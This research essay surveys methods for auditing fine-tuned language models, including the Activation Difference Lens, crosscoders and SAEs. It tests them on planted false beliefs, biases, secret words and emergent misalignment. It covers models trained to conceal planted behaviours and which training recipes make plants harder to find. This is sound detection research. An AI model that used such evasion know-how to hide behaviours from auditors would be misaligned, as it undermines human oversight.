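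### What the first five tokens reveal

The Activation Difference Lens looks for traces of fine-tuning in text that has nothing to do with it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the researchers ran an original model and its fine-tuned version on $N$ = 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. They took the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens and averaged the difference at each position $j$:

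$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(x^{\text{ft}}_{i,j} - x^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\big)$$

Averaging cancels most of what depends on the particular passage and leaves what fine-tuning adds regardless of the text.

The researchers turned these averages into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which worked better. Patchscope runs the fine-tuned model on a prompt of repeated words, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?", and replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$. The model's next-token prediction then tends to be a word related to that vector. The researchers also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the averages at every token while it answered everyday requests, using the highest strength that kept the text coherent.

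The 33 models tested had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false claims from synthetic documents, six showed emergent misalignment, six held a secret word for the game Taboo, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences. At the best position, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. Steering made the models write text that resembled their training data. The cat model mentioned cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

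To test whether an auditor could use this evidence, the researchers gave it to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send a few prompts to both models. Other agents had only chat access and a set of ordinary replies to the same requests. A language model graded each agent's conclusion from 1 to 5. For the false claims, a 2 meant the agent had named the topic, and higher grades required specific claims.

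| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helped, although the abstract's claim that it made agents over 30 times better at identifying details seems to be based on the 1% figure. One model out of 33 would be 3%, so the 1% is presumably a share of individual runs rather than of models. The agents without the lens did well on the Taboo models, whose replies make it clear they are playing a guessing game.

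### Why narrow training leaves a trace

The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. Suppose "cake" makes up one word in 100 of the training documents and one in 10,000 of ordinary text. A model trained only on those documents can lower its loss by making "cake" more likely everywhere, whether or not the text is about baking. The first few tokens of a text provide little context for predicting the next one, which may be why the trace is usually clearest there.

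If this is right, removing the trace should make the model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary text. The researchers tested this by running both models on the same text and replacing the fine-tuned model's component along the average difference with the original model's:

$$\tilde{x} = x^{\text{ft}} + \big(u \cdot (x^{\text{base}} - x^{\text{ft}})\big)\,u, \qquad u = \frac{\bar\delta_j}{\|\bar\delta_j\|}$$

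In three small models trained on false claims, this replacement raised the loss on the training documents. As expected, it lowered the loss on ordinary text for the Qwen and Llama models. For Gemma it raised that loss slightly, but so did the same replacement along the difference between two randomly chosen activations. Fine-tuning seems to have changed Gemma's activations so much that inserting the original model's values along almost any direction raises the loss. The explanation has good support in two of the three models.

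### Finding the training instead of the feature

The agent with the lens usually found the topic but not the details. It named at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 30 of the 33 models but scored 4 or higher on only 10. An agent that reports "professional advice on baking cakes" has identified the documents' topic but not the planted feature, which is the belief that cakes bake at 450°F. The trace would presumably have been similar if the documents had given the correct temperature.

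The trace was still readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat models with the pretrained models from before any chat training. This difference also included everything the models had learned in becoming assistants, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. Ordinary chat training by itself left little or no trace that the lens could read, although it changes a chat model's behaviour far more than fine-tuning on 40,000 documents about cakes, which left a readable one. Training vision-language models on a broader subject area left a weaker trace.

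A dictionary's results might follow a different pattern. The BatchTopK crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version found readable latents for chat training, such as one for false statements. If researchers had ranked the two methods only by their results on narrow plants, they could easily have concluded that the dictionary wasn't worth training.

The lens and a dictionary can also pick up different parts of the same change. Suppose fine-tuning adds a constant vector $c$ to every activation, and a planted direction $v$ only where the claim is relevant:

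$$\delta_t = c + s_t\,v$$

The lens mostly detects $c$, because $s_t$ is nearly always zero in unrelated text. A difference SAE adds its bias $b$ to every reconstruction, so the bias can account for $c$, leaving only $s_t v$ for the latents to reconstruct. In practice the trace varies with the text and the position, so the latents will encode some of it, and an auditor could end up ranking a latent for cakes in general first.

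An experimenter can check for this by subtracting the average difference at each position before training the dictionary. If the planted claim then disappears from the results, the dictionary was relying on the trace. None of the crosscoder tests described earlier included this check, and most of their planted features came from narrow training. Delta-Crosscoder provides the best evidence of finding more than the topic, because its cake latent made the original model endorse 450°F, which a latent for baking alone would be unlikely to do.

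### Does mixing in ordinary text help?

If the trace comes from training on a single subject, adding ordinary text to the training data should weaken it. The researchers added up to 80,000 passages of web text to 40,000 documents about a false claim. Even 4,000 passages weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible, provided the model still learns the intended material.

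That condition matters because the planted belief weakened too. In Llama 3.2 1B, where the trace fell to its baseline with only 4,000 passages, the score for believing the false claims also fell. In the other two models, that score fell much less. Still, a weaker trace could partly reflect a weaker belief, and these experiments can't fully separate the two.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) designed their comparison so that the planted behaviours would be equally strong. A "model organism" is a model that researchers have trained to show a chosen behaviour. They planted false claims about cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each behaviour, they used seven training recipes and two small base models, and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the recipes produced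 the behaviour about equally often. One cake model needed about 2.5 times as many cake examples to match the unmixed version when those examples were mixed with other training data.

When the plants were matched for strength, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data did not consistently make them harder or easier to identify. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, the plant was harder to identify with mixed data in two, easier in two and about as hard in four. The studies also differ in their models, plants and measures, so strength matching may not explain all of their disagreement.

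Mixing in other data can also introduce new differences between the trained model and the original. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to medical questions, for example by choosing lower doses for Asian patients. When they mixed in chat data, a language model could more easily tell the biased model's reasoning on school maths problems from the original's, because the biased model had picked up the style of the added chats. One mixture raised the share of answers with bullet lists from 1.5% to 11.1%.

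There was no trace for the chat data to remove. When Wang and colleagues applied the Activation Difference Lens to the unmixed models, at most about 1% of the tokens were related to the planted bias. This is an important exception because the training set was very narrow, with 1,500 biased examples and 500 unbiased ones. The likely reason is that the loss covered only the choice of answer, and making words about race or dosage more likely everywhere doesn't help a model choose option B. Experimenters should therefore measure the trace before trying to remove it.

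### Plants that are harder to find

In the study by Szablewski and colleagues, the recipe closest to ordinary training produced some of the planted features that were hardest to find. The developers of the open model OLMo 2 published all of its training data, so the researchers could repeat one of its original training stages, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The researchers altered or added less than 2.5% of about 378,000 pairs so that the preferred reply showed the planted behaviour.

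With activation oracles, an investigator identified the behaviour in 10.8% of attempts on models trained this way, compared with 41.1% across all the recipes. The behaviour was often even harder to identify in student models, which had learned it from a teacher model's replies. When the teacher had been fine-tuned with DPO after its normal training, the investigator identified the behaviour in 6.0% of attempts. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that such a student learns from replies in its teacher's usual style and never sees the unnatural texts that the experimenters wrote.

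They also tried a public SAE with 16,384 latents on the Gemma models, using prompts unrelated to the plants. Scores were high even when they looked for submarines in a model trained to prefer Italian food, so there was little signal and they left SAEs out of their main results. The SAE had never been trained on the planted models, and the prompts may not have activated the planted features. The SAE would also have missed a natural feature that was absent from the prompts.

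Other planted features are harder to find because of how dictionaries learn. A weak plant on one token in 10,000 reduces the training loss far less than an average latent does, whereas a natural feature such as French text is common and strong. A dictionary also can't learn a plant that its training text never activates. In Gaperon's case, adding triggers to the dictionary's training text made ablation work much better. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's artificial data, all three crosscoder designs learned the concepts shared by both models before those that only one model had. A crosscoder whose training ends too soon may therefore find the shared natural features and miss a planted one.

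Some planted features are hard to find because the experimenter trained the model to conceal them. In AuditBench, tools that read the activations slightly lowered the agent's success on models trained with KTO not to confess. A model that picked up a preference by accident in ordinary training would not have been trained to conceal it.

Poor training may also hide a planted feature. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the OLMo models and found that the logit lens gave more relevant words in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. In their own medical models, the pattern depended on the bias: models with better medical accuracy gave more relevant words for race, but models with better chat quality gave fewer for gender. These correlations don't show that the damage itself hid the planted features. Still, before blaming a dictionary for missing a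 feature, an experimenter should check that the model can still hold a normal conversation.

None of these studies compares a planted feature with a natural one of the same strength and frequency. The evidence from the lens suggests that planted features are easier to find, since it easily detects narrow planted features but barely detects the effects of chat training. For dictionaries the question is open, and the answer could differ between a model trained on 40,000 documents about cakes and one with a rare trigger.

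### How much each design tells the experimenter

The more natural the design, the less certain the experimenter is about what to look for. The table compares five designs. A feature's causal role is what the model does with it.

| Design | Direction | When it is active | Causal role | How natural its origin is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic data | Exact | Exact | None, as no language model is involved | Artificial throughout |
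| Vector added to real activations | Exact at that layer | Exact at that layer | Later layers may respond, but the model never learned to use it | Artificial feature among real ones |
| Plant made by fine-tuning | Estimated afterwards | Relevant inputs are known, activity on each token is not | Behaviour is known, but tests must link a direction to it | Learned by the model, usually late and from narrow data |
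| Plant made during pretraining | Estimated, with no clean original to subtract | As for fine-tuning | As for fine-tuning, with no original model for comparison | Learned alongside everything else, from content that someone chose |
| Natural feature | Unknown, or estimated from labelled examples | Estimated from labels | Unknown until tested | Fully natural |

Repeating a later training stage with altered data, as Szablewski and colleagues did, falls between fine-tuning and pretraining. The planted feature arises more naturally than with fine-tuning, and the experimenter can still train a clean version for comparison. The drawback is the compute needed to run the full stage for each model.

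### Choosing a design for a claim

Only synthetic data can support a claim about how many of a dictionary's latents are false. Jiralerspong and Bricken could count false latents in their artificial data, but on real models they had to use an indirect test. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's decoder vector, and steered each model with its own version of the vector. A language model rated how similar the effects were, and they took a low rating as evidence that the latent was exclusive to one model. But the rating could also be low because the map had translated the vector badly, and these ratings can't be used to count the exclusive features that the crosscoder missed.

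Adding a vector to a model's activations is well suited to testing an SAE's sensitivity, such as how strong and how common a direction must be before the SAE learns a latent for it. The rest of the activations are the model's own, and the experimenter can vary the vector's strength and frequency separately. Fine-tuning doesn't allow this because the experimenter can't choose the size of the direction it produces.

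To test claims about auditing, the experimenter needs to plant a feature that changes the model's behaviour, without the auditor knowing what it is. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs do poorly at detecting or steering with concepts that are already known, but do well at suggesting concepts that nobody had thought of. Their evidence for the weakness includes 113 classification tasks on which SAE latents added nothing to a simple classifier that read the activations directly. One of their examples of successful discovery is a study that used an SAE to suggest which concepts in news headlines predict readers' engagement.

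If Peng and colleagues are right, many planting tests measure the wrong skill. An experimenter who uses trigger labels to choose the best latent is testing detection, and a simple classifier would probably detect the trigger just as well. Peng and colleagues' positive examples are also incomplete, because nobody knows which concepts the SAE failed to suggest. A blind test could measure such failures by counting how many planted features appear among the SAE's suggestions.

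Testing claims about what models learn by themselves requires either features planted during ordinary training or natural features. For natural features, it is difficult to establish a reliable reference direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions for flattery, evil and hallucination that another method had found in Llama and compared them with all 131,072 latents of their crosscoder. The highest cosine similarities were 0.38, 0.35 and 0.26, well above chance but far below the usual thresholds. The crosscoder may lack a latent for flattery, or the direction may combine several features that each have their own latent. Combining several latents was enough to transfer the flattery direction to Qwen, where it had a similar effect, which favours the second explanation. If the feature had been planted by adding a vector, the experimenter would have known from the start that there was only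 one direction to find.

### Adding realism cheaply

Dilution is the most obvious way to make a fine-tuned plant more realistic, but the experimenter has to measure the behaviour again afterwards and restore its strength if it has dropped. Otherwise a harder search may just mean a weaker plant. Training a student on the replies of a planted model is a cheap alternative. Another is to keep only part of the adapter's correction:

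$$W' = W + q\,BA, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1$$

Wang and colleagues tried this on a model with a bias about patients' age. At $q = 0.8$, the model still showed the bias in about three quarters of the relevant questions, about the same as at full strength, and its other abilities were closer to the original model's. At $q = 0.6$, the bias was too weak to count as planted. The correction still points in the same direction at each weight matrix, so the experimenter loses little certainty.

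Planting several unrelated features in one model also makes it harder to find them by reading the average difference. If 20 plants add perpendicular vectors of equal length to that average, its cosine with each of them is $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22, but a dictionary can still give every plant its own latent. Using several plants also lets the experimenter estimate a recovery rate from a single model. Finding 12 of 20 plants gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%, if the plants are independent, while finding the only plant in a model is compatible with almost any rate. The additional training is modest, and Slocum and colleagues have already put 40 claims into one Llama model.

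Some planted features can be harmless decoys, like the true claims among those 40. If a search ranks the true facts as high as the false ones, it is detecting recent training rather than anything specific to false beliefs. Finding a decoy is a success for a method meant to list every change, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand what the method should find.

An unplanted twin can show whether a search has found more than the trace left by training. For the cake claims, the twin should be trained on the same number of documents, all recommending 350°F. An auditor who sees only a trace of baking will describe both models in the same way. If the auditor reports the wrong temperature for only one of the models, the trace can't explain the difference. The twin requires only one more training run, and the experimenter remains just as certain about what was planted in the original model.

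If several planted models already exist, they can partly stand in for twins. Szablewski and colleagues applied the judge that checks for submarines to the models trained on cakes and Italian food. With activation oracles, the false alarm rate was at most 6.4% in the earlier of the two layers tested and zero in the later one. Nearly all the false alarms came from one prompt, about a dystopian future with intelligent machines. This check needs no further training, but a cake model can't show whether a search for submarines is picking up military topics in general. Testing that still requires a twin trained on military texts without submarines.
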